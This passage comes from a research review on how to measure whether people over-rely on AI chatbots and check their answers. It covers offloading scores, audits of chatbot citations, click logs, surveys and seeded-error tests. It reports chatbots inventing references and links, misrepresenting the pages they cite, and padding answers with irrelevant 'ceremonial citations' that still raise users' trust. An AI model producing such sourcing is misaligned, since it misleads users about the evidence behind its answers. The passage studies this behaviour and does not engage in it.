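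Message counts can even be higher for people who rely less on the AI. A patient who sends ten messages may be questioning an answer that another patient accepted after one. Time spent has the same weakness, and with clicks on sources, researchers must also decide what to divide the count by.

### Comparing use with what would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual measures ask what the person would have done without the tool. In a common laboratory version, people give an answer, see the AI's advice, and answer again. Researchers then calculate the "weight of advice":

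$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

If someone guesses that a ready meal contains 2 grams of salt, the AI says 4, and the person settles on 3, the weight given to the AI's answer is 0.5, because they moved halfway toward it. Calculating this weight requires a first answer, which Zheng and colleagues point out learners may not have. People often ask a chatbot because they have no idea what the answer is. Ibrahim and colleagues add that someone may accept part of a chatbot's answer and doubt the rest.

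The Offloading Score, which Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) introduced in May 2026, estimates the missing comparison from a recording of someone's work:

1. Software records the person's clicks and keystrokes and takes screenshots.
2. Language models turn the recording into a list of $n$ steps, such as testing a timer or asking the AI to redesign a page.
3. GPT-5.2 identifies the steps in which an AI helped and rewrites each one as the steps an average person would have taken to reach the same goal without AI.
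4. These replacements produce an imagined workflow of $m$ steps, which is usually longer than the real one.

The score is the fraction of steps that the AI saved:

$$\text{Offloading Score} = \frac{m-n}{m}$$

Suppose someone takes 100 steps, ten of them with AI, and the model estimates that those ten would have required 60 steps by hand. Then $m$ is 150 and the score is 50/150, or about 0.33.

The result depends heavily on how GPT-5.2 rewrites a participant's steps. In one case, a participant accepted the AI's changes for making an app fit phone screens. GPT-5.2 replaced that step with nine, including running automated tests and writing a description of the changes. A programmer in a hurry might have skipped both, and leaving them out would lower the score. When 20 participants rated samples of the steps generated for them, they agreed that over 60% were reasonable and disagreed with 15%.

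To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 experienced freelance programmers to build small web apps with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should score the one-hour group higher. That group did score higher, averaging 0.451 against 0.308 ($p = 0.018$, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time). The best of the usage counts they compared, the share of the final code that came from AI, was 0.152 for the one-hour group and 0.052 for the four-hour group, but it varied so much between people that the difference was not significant ($p = 0.072$). Self-reported mental effort was almost the same in both groups.

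The number of AI-assisted steps was also nearly the same, at 17 and 18 per person, but the hurried programmers handed more work to the AI each time and were about twice as likely to reuse its output directly.

This is promising evidence, though it does not show that the simulation is necessary. A simpler figure, the percentage of all steps that involved AI, also separated the groups, at 16.4% and 9.7% ($p = 0.03$). Padmakumar and colleagues reported this percentage but did not include it among the rival measures. The study covered only 40 people, one kind of work and one cause of reliance, so it is too early to say how much the imagined workflow adds.

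### Adapting the score to information seeking

This method suits programming because most of the work happens on a screen. Someone with a health question may look for an answer off screen, by reading a leaflet, ringing a friend or thinking it through. Counting steps would treat a phone call to a pharmacist the same as a click on a link, so a version for information seeking would need to weight steps by time or effort. Researchers would also have to specify whether the imagined alternative includes search engines with AI summaries.

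Using an "average person" as the baseline causes a larger problem, because the measure can give the retired nurse and the other patient from the diet example the same score. Suppose that asking the chatbot takes each of them two steps, and that an average person would need eight steps to find the answer without it. Both then score $(8-2)/8 = 0.75$.

Estimating each person's own alternative helps with the nurse, who might reach the charity's guidance in four steps and so would score 0.5. But the other patient might try one search, fail to understand the results and give up. His $m$ would be 1 and his score $(1-2)/1 = -1$, which makes him look far less reliant than the nurse. So $m$ has to be the number of steps he would need to get an equally good answer. If that is 20, he scores 0.9. If he could not get one at all, $m$ has no value, and researchers should record his case separately.

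Recording people's screens while they look up symptoms would be intrusive. Cheng and colleagues' study suggests a partial solution. A tool analyzed participants' chat histories, and the participants shared only the resulting labels with the researchers. This keeps the text of the conversations private, but chat histories alone do not show what people would have done without the chatbot.

### How a wrong definition shows itself

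A definition of reliance is probably wrong if it ranks heavy expert users as the most dependent people in a group. Definitions that compare each user with an average person are prone to this mistake. When a pharmacist asks a chatbot a question she could have answered from memory, such a definition counts all the steps a layperson would have needed as steps she saved, so the more she uses the chatbot, the more dependent she appears.

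Padmakumar and colleagues asked participants ten questions about how their own apps worked. Higher reliance scores went with poorer understanding, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.145). About 30% of participants had moderate to high reliance scores and still understood their code well. Several of them had used AI to learn how to build features that they could not have built alone. When the researchers excluded this group, the correlation strengthened to −0.440, and they used the remaining participants to set a threshold for overreliance. Leaving out people who do not fit a trend will strengthen almost any trend, so this threshold needs testing on new people.

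Of the participants who scored high but understood little, seven answered a question about their reasons. Four of them said that they could have done the task themselves and had used AI out of habit or to save time. These four did not know what the AI had done, whereas several of the learners understood the result but could not have produced it unaided. A single score for "dependence" would have to rank one group above the other, though they lacked different things.

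Low reliance scores can also mislead. Padmakumar and colleagues interviewed two people who had relied little on AI, and both said they would have used it more if they had known what it could do. They were unfamiliar with the tool, so their low reliance doesn't show that they could do without it.

Researchers can check a measure of reliance for errors before a large study by trying it on people whose situation they already know. Medical librarians who use chatbots all day should score as more independent on health questions than patients who have no other source. If they don't, the researchers should change the definition before collecting more data.

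## Checking whether people can reach the primary sources

A reliance score doesn't measure whether someone could find the evidence behind a chatbot's answer. The retired nurse in the diet example clicked on no links, yet she could have found the charity's guidance in a few minutes. Clicking habits vary with how much time people have and how much they care about the question, so people who can reach a source may not do so.

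People's ability to reach the primary sources depends partly on the AI and partly on the person, so researchers need two tests. An access audit checks whether the AI's answers lead to the primary sources, and a search test checks whether people can find those sources without the AI.

### How an access audit works

Auditors begin with questions people have actually asked. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It covers subjects that require expertise and in which companies have something to sell, so its results describe risky questions better than everyday ones.

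Next, the auditors collect the AI's answers, preferably through the website or app that the public uses. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit that looked for AI-generated pages among chatbots' sources, used a program to put each question to four chatbots and click the button that reveals the sources. Researchers often use the companies' programming interface (API) instead, which can change the result. In Amani and colleagues' data, Grok's answers cited an average of 0.7 links for ordinary users and 5.7 through the API. Differences in the questions and the version of Grok may explain part of the gap.

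The auditors then split each answer into claims that can be true or false on their own. For example, "bananas are high in potassium, so people with advanced kidney disease may need to limit them" contains two claims. For each claim, they ask five questions in order and stop at the first "no":

1. Does the answer cite a source for the claim?
2. Does the link work?
3. Can anyone read the page without paying or logging in?
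4. Does the page support the claim?
5. Is the page the primary source?

Suppose auditors collect 25 answers about diet and kidney disease and split them into 200 claims. The numbers below are invented, but some of the losses are similar to those in real audits.

| Stage | Claims left | Share of all 200 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 200 | 100% | – |
| Answer cites a source | 150 | 75% | 75% |
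| Link works | 138 | 69% | 92% |
| Page is open to read | 120 | 60% | 87% |
| Page supports the claim | 84 | 42% | 70% |
| Page is the primary source | 21 | 10.5% | 25% |

The 179 claims that dropped out may still be true. The audit shows only that a reader can't get from the answer to the primary source in one click. The auditors should also check whether the other 63 supporting pages link to the primary source. If 30 of them link to a primary source that opens and supports the claim, a reader can reach the primary source for 51 claims, or 25.5%, within two clicks.

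The final percentage is also less precise than it looks. Even if the 200 claims were independent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. Claims from the same answer often share sources, so the real uncertainty is larger. Adding more answers would reduce this uncertainty more than splitting the same 25 answers into smaller claims.

### What audits have found

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten AI systems gave in answer to research questions. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% did not open. The researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see whether the page had ever existed. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy, and 3% to 13% of all links fell into this group.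 The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have been real.

Auditors can't rely entirely on a simple program for this stage, because some websites, especially those of academic publishers, block automated visitors. In a second set of answers, this affected 7% to 17% of the links. When Rao and colleagues tried such pages with browser software, 99.7% were live. But a live page may still be behind a paywall, and the audits contain little evidence on how often that happens.

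Invented links may be becoming rarer. Amani and colleagues sorted links in a similar way and found that only 1% to 2% were invented. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, giving three AI systems a link checker cut the share of confirmed broken links to below 1%.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers to 30 news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including missing sources, unverifiable sources, and sources that did not contain the claim.

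Gemini accounts for most of that figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%. The test also differed from ordinary use because its questions asked the assistants to use the participating broadcaster's own material where possible. And the broadcasters have an interest in the result, since AI answers compete with their news.

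Their examples are still useful to auditors because they show that a long list of sources proves little. Perplexity answered a question about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico with nine links to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, one of them to a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". Gemini cited Wikipedia for a claim about Elon Musk, Wikipedia cited the newspaper Le Monde, and the Le Monde article was behind a paywall.

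The BBC had run a smaller study earlier in 2025. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's own sample with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. There appears to have been no second international round. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The closest thing to a successor is Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a project in which the UK fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions, including some on voter ID and asylum support, and found that the chatbots were inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. Unlike the EBU and BBC, Full Fact was not comparing chatbots with its own news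 coverage.

Larger audits in 2026 used AI models to compare claims with sources, after checking samples of the models' judgments against people's. Seo and colleagues examined 761,495 citations from ten AI models and found that 30.6% misrepresented the page they cited. That is a share of citations, so it isn't directly comparable to the EBU and BBC's 31%, which is a share of answers. For example, 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations misrepresented their source, but it gave nearly 13 citations per answer, so 62.9% of its answers contained at least one misrepresentation.

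Amani and colleagues counted claims, which is the most useful unit for an access audit because it includes claims with no citation. The citation next to a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims rested on pages that the chatbot had found but did not cite. Companies could fix this by showing those pages. At least 15% to 20% of claims matched no page that the chatbot had cited or found. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims were less accurate, scoring 2.84 out of 5 compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

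Only 17.5% of the citations in Seo and colleagues' audit led to official institutions, and 8.8% led to research. Blogs and social media accounted for 29.2%, and company websites for 21.1%. These categories are only a rough guide, because a company's website can be the primary source for the price of its own product. The difference was clear, though, on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. All ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

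Models that chose better sources did not necessarily represent them more accurately. GPT-5 cited unsuitable types of source only 8% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of the pages it cited. Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12.3% of the pages it cited but chose unsuitable types of source 30.1% of the time. An audit that measured only one of these rates would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for some users. Newer models may do better on both.

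### Testing whether people can find the source

In the corresponding test of people, researchers take claims from the audit and ask each participant to find the sources. Participants might have ten minutes per claim and be allowed to use a search engine, a library or the telephone, but not a chatbot. The researchers also have to switch off AI summaries in the search engine, because those are AI intermediaries too.

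The researchers need to find the sources beforehand. They should also include a few claims that have no source, for which the right answer is "no source". Participants point to the supporting passage, so that a promising title alone doesn't count. For each claim, the researchers record whether the participant found the primary source, a reliable page that reports it, an unsuitable page, or nothing, and how long the search took.

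The nurse might trace eight of ten dietary claims this way, while the other patient might trace two. Because everyone is told to look, the test separates ability from habit better than a count of clicks does. It probably shows people at their best, since someone tired and worried at home may give up after two minutes.

Even trained people have trouble with this task. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, 2026) found this when they watched 16 academic researchers, mostly doctoral students, use AI for their own work. All of them had already planned to use AI for that work. They shared their screens for half an hour and described what they were thinking. They did not know until later that the study was about verification.

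Several of their attempts to reach a source failed:

- One participant asked three times for sources on a new research topic. The chatbot supplied invented references in a convincing academic format and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant.
- Two others followed links to a missing page or the wrong page.
- Some searched within a paper for a claim but found nothing, because the chatbot had reworded it. One found the right passage only after shortening "mind perception theory" to "mind perception".
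- One discarded a paper because the search tool Consensus had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. This participant distrusted the tool's chatbot but trusted its label.

Some sources with relevant titles also did not support the claims, and participants could discover this only by opening them. The AIs only occasionally indicated where in a document a claim came from, for example by giving a page number.

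The study is too small to show how common each problem is, and most participants used versions of ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which is an old model. Still, it suggests that the search test should use claims in the chatbot's own wording, since rewording was one of the obstacles. Tidying up the claims first would make the test easier than real life.

### How the display of sources changes what people do

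The layout of an answer affects how many sources people look at, even if their ability to reach those sources stays the same. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, randomly assigned 372 people in the US to one of four chatbot layouts and asked them to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Every layout used the same AI model, which gave about 26 citations per person.

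One layout hid the list of sources behind a button, and another showed each source when the user hovered over its number. The third listed all the sources below the answer, and the fourth put them in a sidebar next to the sentences they supported. People hovered over source cards 33 times on average with the sidebar, 26 times with the list below the answer, and about six times with each of the other two layouts.

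People did not read sources more in the layouts where they glanced at them more. Those whose sources were hidden behind a button opened and read sources 4.5 times on average, for a total of 69 seconds. Those with the sidebar did so 2.6 times, for 52 seconds, and those with the mouse-over cards 1.2 times, for 23 seconds. In every layout, people opened fewer than one full source per round of conversation, although they had to cite at least four sources in the essay.

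The sidebar seemed to help most when there were many citations. With few citations, people with the sidebar wrote essays that scored worse for critical thinking than those of people with the hidden list, but their relative scores improved as the number of citations rose. An AI model graded the essays, and the differences were modest. He and Liu found no significant effect of layout on how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they found it.

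A company could double the number of sources its users look at by redesigning the page, without anyone becoming better at finding or understanding sources. Auditors should therefore record the layout along with the date and the version of the AI. It would also be worth repeating the search test with the AI's answer and links on the screen. The difference between the two scores would show how much the links help people who could not find the source alone.

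### Sources that close and readers who cannot judge them

An access audit only shows which sources people can reach on the day it is done. A newspaper or charity needs visitors to justify the cost of a page, and may delete the page or start charging for it if AI answers leave too few visitors. So every link in an audit could work while the publishers are running out of money. Good sources can also disappear quickly for other reasons. Seo and colleagues describe a model that answered a question about climate change in the US by citing the Fifth National Climate Assessment, on a government site that had gone offline months earlier. Repeating the audit with the same claims would show how many sources people can no longer reach, and auditors can also record whether a public archive holds a copy.

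Some people will reach the primary source but be unable to judge it. The other patient in the diet example could open a clinical trial and still not know whether its participants were as ill as he is, or whether a small difference between two groups means anything. The search test can include a question such as "Does this study apply to someone with your condition?" For this patient, a charity's plain-language guide may be a better check on the chatbot than the trial, even though the audit would count the guide as secondary. Auditors should therefore report the share of claims with any open, supporting source alongside the share with a primary one. In the kidney example, these shares were 42% and 10.5%.

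## Recording how often people check AI answers

A search test shows whether people can find a source when a researcher asks them to. Measuring how often they verify an AI's claims at home requires a record of ordinary behavior. Researchers can track people's browsing, change what some people see and compare the results, or ask people what they do. Most published figures are counts of clicks on links, because clicks are much easier to record than checks.

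### Browser logs

The first large measurement was Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. In March of that year, 900 US adults let software track the web pages they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

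Unlike survey answers, logs aren't affected by how careful people want to appear. But Pew's logs contained only the addresses of pages and the times of visits, so the researchers had to infer the clicks. In April they ran every search again, collected the links that Google showed, and counted a click if the next page the person visited matched one of them. If Google had changed its results since March, a real click would look like a visit to an unrelated site. They also collected no more than three links from each summary. The 1% is therefore probably too low, though the true figure would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion.

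A bigger problem is that Google adds summaries to some kinds of searches more often than others. It showed one for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website and will click on it, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may not click on anything, even without a summary. PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, reported that Google dismissed the study for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

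Pew's researchers addressed part of this objection in a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). They used a statistical model that accounted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. The gap remained, but they say their data cannot show whether the summaries caused it.

In their model, someone one standard deviation more inclined to click than the average person had about five times the average person's odds of clicking on a result. That difference is larger than the one between pages with and without a summary. A country's average click rate is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular group within it clicks, such as patients with a serious illness.

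### Randomized changes to the interface

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, removed Google's AI summaries for a random subset of participants to test whether the summaries cause people to click less. A Chrome extension recorded the searches and clicks of 1,065 US participants for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension also removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 had all their searches redirected to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

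Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summaries made 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid links to outside websites, and people whose summaries the extension removed made 0.61, so the summaries reduced clicks by 38%. On the other searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search), so some other difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the result.

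In both the group that lost the summaries and the group that kept them, over 95% of people noticed no change to Google or weren't sure whether there had been one. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5. A company that tracked only satisfaction would not have seen that the summaries led people to open fewer websites.

PPC Land reports that Agarwal and Sen revised their estimates in June 2026 to 0.37 clicks per search with summaries and 0.62 without, a reduction of 39.8%. People clicked on nothing in 73% of searches with summaries and 54% without. The effect was clear for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, but was not distinguishable from zero when people wanted to reach a particular site or buy something.

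The revised paper also tested Google's claim that summaries lead to fewer but better visits. People in the two groups were about equally likely to return to the search results or to leave a page within ten seconds, and they spent about the same amount of time on pages. So the visits that summaries prevent are not mostly accidental. In an article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks.

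The experiment and Pew's logs show a similar relative drop in clicks on pages with summaries. In Pew's data, about 9% of visits to those pages led to a click of either kind, about 40% below the 15% for other pages. But the click rate was much higher in the experiment, where 27% of searches with summaries led to at least one click. Pew counted visits to search pages, including repeat visits for the same search, and looked only at the next page a person opened. Agarwal and Sen counted searches, recorded clicks directly, and recruited people who browsed a lot on a desktop computer. A regulator who compared the 9% from 2025 with the 27% from 2026 would wrongly conclude that clicking had tripled.

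Many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or found ways around it, so those who stayed may have been the people who liked AI Mode most. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people who saw Google as usual. The experiment lasted only two weeks, covered only desktop computers, and recruited its participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. People who search on their phones, or who have grown used to summaries over several years, may behave differently.

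### Surveys and their denominators

Surveys can cover checks that never appear in a browser, such as asking a pharmacist, and can ask people for their reasons. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified its answers some of the time, 39 said never, and 14 said always. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources, and reading what others had said about the topic. Since "some of the time" could mean once a day or once a year, these figures don't show how many answers people check.

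Survey results are also easy to misquote, because the same answers can produce very different percentages. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they clicked through to the original news source. The table shows the share who said "always" or "often".

| Where they found the news | Share of all respondents | Share of those who use it for news |
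|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 42% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% |

The first column comes from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), and the second from its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). The two chatbot figures are consistent, because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is 3.8%, which rounds to 4%. The other 91% had no chatbot news answers to click through from.

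The 4% has nevertheless spread as a figure for chatbot users. PPC Land reported that the survey had asked chatbot users and that only 4% of them regularly clicked through. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes the figure correctly in the body, but its list of key points puts the 4% in the same sentence as a figure for "active users" without mentioning that the 4% covers everyone.

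In the first column, chatbot users appear to click far less often than search engine users, but in the second they click almost as often. The mistake also distorts comparisons between countries. In South Korea, 8% of all respondents regularly clicked through from chatbots, but they made up 56% of the people who used chatbots for news.

Publishers can use the 4% to see how much of the public regularly reaches news sites through chatbots, but the 42% is the better measure of whether chatbot users look at sources. The 42% may not apply to people who ask chatbots about their health, because people who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in it. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents.

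### Comparing what people say with what they do

The 42% figure is also self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that people's answers may not match their behavior. Observed rates were much lower in a user study described in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026). People using ChatGPT hovered over its references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates for any chatbot in the study. The comparison is rough because the study's tasks and participants differed from the survey's.

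For AI summaries in search engines, the gap between surveys and logs is wider. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen such summaries said they always or often clicked on the links in them. The report's description of this as broadly in line with Pew's logs seems generous. If a third of people clicked on a link in one in four of the summaries they saw, they would produce clicks in about 8% of visits, but Pew found 1%. The survey covered six countries and took place a few months after Pew collected its data, but neither difference is likely to explain an eightfold gap.

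Groups with a commercial interest in the results commissioned some of the other surveys. The polling company Ipsos surveyed people in the UK for AOP, a trade body for online publishers, whose members lose money when fewer people visit their sites. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026), Richard Reeves of AOP reported that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response. The figures were 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode. Publishers benefit from evidence that AI is keeping readers away, yet the 34% is far above the rate in Pew's logs. Respondents were predicting what they would do, which is probably even less reliable than recalling what they did.

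Tobitt (2025), in *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*, reported on a survey for a digital marketing agency in which 85% of 1,000 US adults said they at least sometimes clicked on a website link after an AI summary, and only 4.4% said they never did. This suggests more clicking than Pew's logs do, but part of the conflict arises because surveys usually count people and logs usually count visits. A person who sees 100 summaries in a month and clicks after nine of them can truthfully answer "sometimes", so 85% of people and 9% of visits could both be right.

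### Why a click is not a check

Even with a complete record of clicks, researchers would not know how often people check AI answers, because people open sources for many reasons. The Reuters Institute found that 51% of people who click through from chatbots to news sources do so for more detail. In the same survey, 44% clicked to verify the news and 43% to find out about the source, according to a chart that The Decoder reproduced. The percentages total more than 100%, so some people had more than one reason.

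If regular clickers have the same reasons as other clickers, about 18% of people who use chatbots for news (44% of 42%) click regularly at least partly to verify. That is less than half the headline figure, and it still depends on people describing their own behavior accurately.

Clicking through to sources can even be a sign of trust. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may use the links to dig deeper instead of testing the answer. It also notes that people may come to trust the answers after finding that the sources support them.

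A person can also check an answer without clicking on any of its links. They might visit a hospital's website the next morning, phone a pharmacist, or compare the answer with a leaflet or what they remember from work. Some online checks are also hard to identify in the logs. Pew's researchers sorted the next action after each search into categories, such as "continuing to search Google" and leaving for a different site. Someone who doubted a summary and typed a new search to test it would fall into the first category, along with people who had moved on to an unrelated search.

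A missing click is also hard to interpret, because a log would not show whether the person trusted or distrusted the source. According to Reeves, about a third of people in the Ipsos survey who completely trusted a source felt no need to click on it, as did about a third of those who completely distrusted it.

### Citations raise trust even when few people check them

Most people never open most of the links they see, but the links may still affect what they believe. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant pages found by Google, while others saw random pages from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the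 moon might come with a link about tax.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations raised trust more than random ones, but five citations raised it no more than one. So a company can make its chatbot seem more trustworthy by adding irrelevant links, as long as few people look at them.

Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed the web address. People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), but 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) did so at least once. The same behavior therefore looks less common when measured per answer than per person.

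People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The paper's summary describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked citations, but the researchers did not assign anyone to check. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look at its sources, which is the explanation Ding and colleagues favor. Checking could also have lowered trust directly, especially for someone who found that the link was irrelevant. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as other people trusted answers with no citations (7.55 and 7.73), which fits both explanations. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask a random half of the participants to check.

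The effect of citations seems to depend on how easily people can use them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two experiments with a chatbot that answered questions about data, such as how many shoppers reached the checkout. Its citations linked to the calculation behind each claim. Citations tended to raise people's ratings of the claims' accuracy when the chatbot was always right, and to lower their ratings of its wrong claims when it sometimes made errors. Links may therefore help people check claims when they lead to the exact evidence, whereas Ding and colleagues' participants saw only an address.

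### Using AI to check AI

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of people who used chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was. This was especially common in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and where trust in news is low. Asking a chatbot may be sensible if the local newspapers are government mouthpieces, but the chatbot is then judging the sources that people would need in order to check it. If it wrongly dismisses a good newspaper, its users lose one way of discovering the mistake.

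In Warren and colleagues' survey, the two least common ways to verify an answer were asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots. The researchers also interviewed eight AI users about possible designs for showing a chatbot's confidence. One participant said she would assume a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others thought a confidence score meant the probability that the answer was right, or the share of the answer that came from the source. Confidence scores may therefore lead people who misunderstand them to check less.

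Researchers have to decide which of these steps count as verification. If a user asks "Are you sure?" and the chatbot repeats itself, he gains little new evidence. Asking a second company's chatbot is somewhat better, but as Goldman's analysis of agreement showed, it adds little if the two chatbots share the same errors. If either chatbot leads him to a document and he reads the relevant passage, he has checked the claim against a source, even though an AI helped him find it. It would be sensible to record these three cases separately and count only the third as a full check.

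### Recording checks answer by answer

A better record would combine a log with questions about particular answers. With people's consent, researchers could pick random answers from each person's chat history, show them to the person the next day, and ask whether they had done anything to check each one. A browser log from the day of the chat would show online checks, and the person could add phone calls and conversations. Asking about a specific answer from yesterday should produce fewer errors than asking how often someone "usually" checks. Researchers should sample only a few answers per person, because repeated questions about checking would probably make people check more.

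Suppose 50 patients each report on ten AI answers about their health, and they checked 60 of the 500 answers, a verification rate of 12%. Ten patients might have made 50 of those checks and another ten made one each, while the other 30 made none. Reporting only the 12% would then hide that 60% of the patients never checked an answer and that 20% checked half of theirs.

Researchers should also record what each question was about and how much harm a mistake could have done. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% of people said they double-checked when the subject was important or the stakes were high. A person who checks every answer about his medicines and none about film trivia is using his time well, but his overall rate of checking could be very low if he mostly asks about films. Researchers should therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of question.

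A pilot study would need to test whether the next-day questions change the behavior they are supposed to measure. The simplest test is to log the browsing of two groups and give the questions to only one. If that group starts opening more sources than the other, the questions are changing how often people check AI answers.

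## Testing whether people catch wrong AI answers

Someone can open a source for every AI answer and still miss the mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many of the 1,503 US adults surveyed said they checked AI output, for example by comparing it with other websites. A survey like this cannot show how many mistakes they found.

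Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave people some wrong AI answers with links to real, mostly accurate pages. People who opened none of the links ended up with the right answer 24% of the time. Those who opened at least one did so 37% of the time, so they were still wrong in most cases.

In a seeded-error test, researchers plant mistakes in AI answers and count how many people notice them. The retired nurse from the diet example might do well on the test while checking very little, because she knows the subject.

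### Running the test

1. The researchers choose questions from one subject that participants might plausibly ask and that have a correct answer. They write down the answer and its source beforehand.
2. Each participant answers a question alone and says how confident they are. "I don't know" is an option.
3. The participant then sees an AI's answer to the same question. The researchers know what share of these answers is wrong. Ideally they use mistakes that the AI has really made, since invented ones may be easier to spot, and include some omissions, such as a missing side effect.
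4. The participant can do whatever they would do at home, such as opening links, searching the web or phoning a pharmacist. If the researchers forbid this, the test covers only the mistakes people can spot from the answer itself.
5. The participant gives a final answer, and the researchers compare it with the correct one.
6. At the end, the researchers show the participant every wrong answer next to the correct one and its source. Otherwise someone might go home believing a false claim about a medicine.

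How often people catch an AI's mistakes depends on the size of the mistakes and on what counts as catching them. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers planted in its ratings, and with 10% of its correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But they changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 17% of the cases without. Researchers should therefore record both whether people noticed a problem and whether their final answer was right.

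### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The two standard measures come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

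Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Suppose the nurse and the other patient each answer 40 diet questions, and the AI is wrong on ten of them. Without the AI, the nurse gets 70% of the questions right and the other patient gets 20%. With the AI, the other patient accepts every answer it gives.

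| | Nurse | Other patient |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, AI right | 21 | 6 |
| Wrong at first, AI right | 9 | 24 |
| – switched to the right answer | 6 | 24 |
| Right at first, AI wrong | 7 | 2 |
| – kept the right answer | 5 | 0 |
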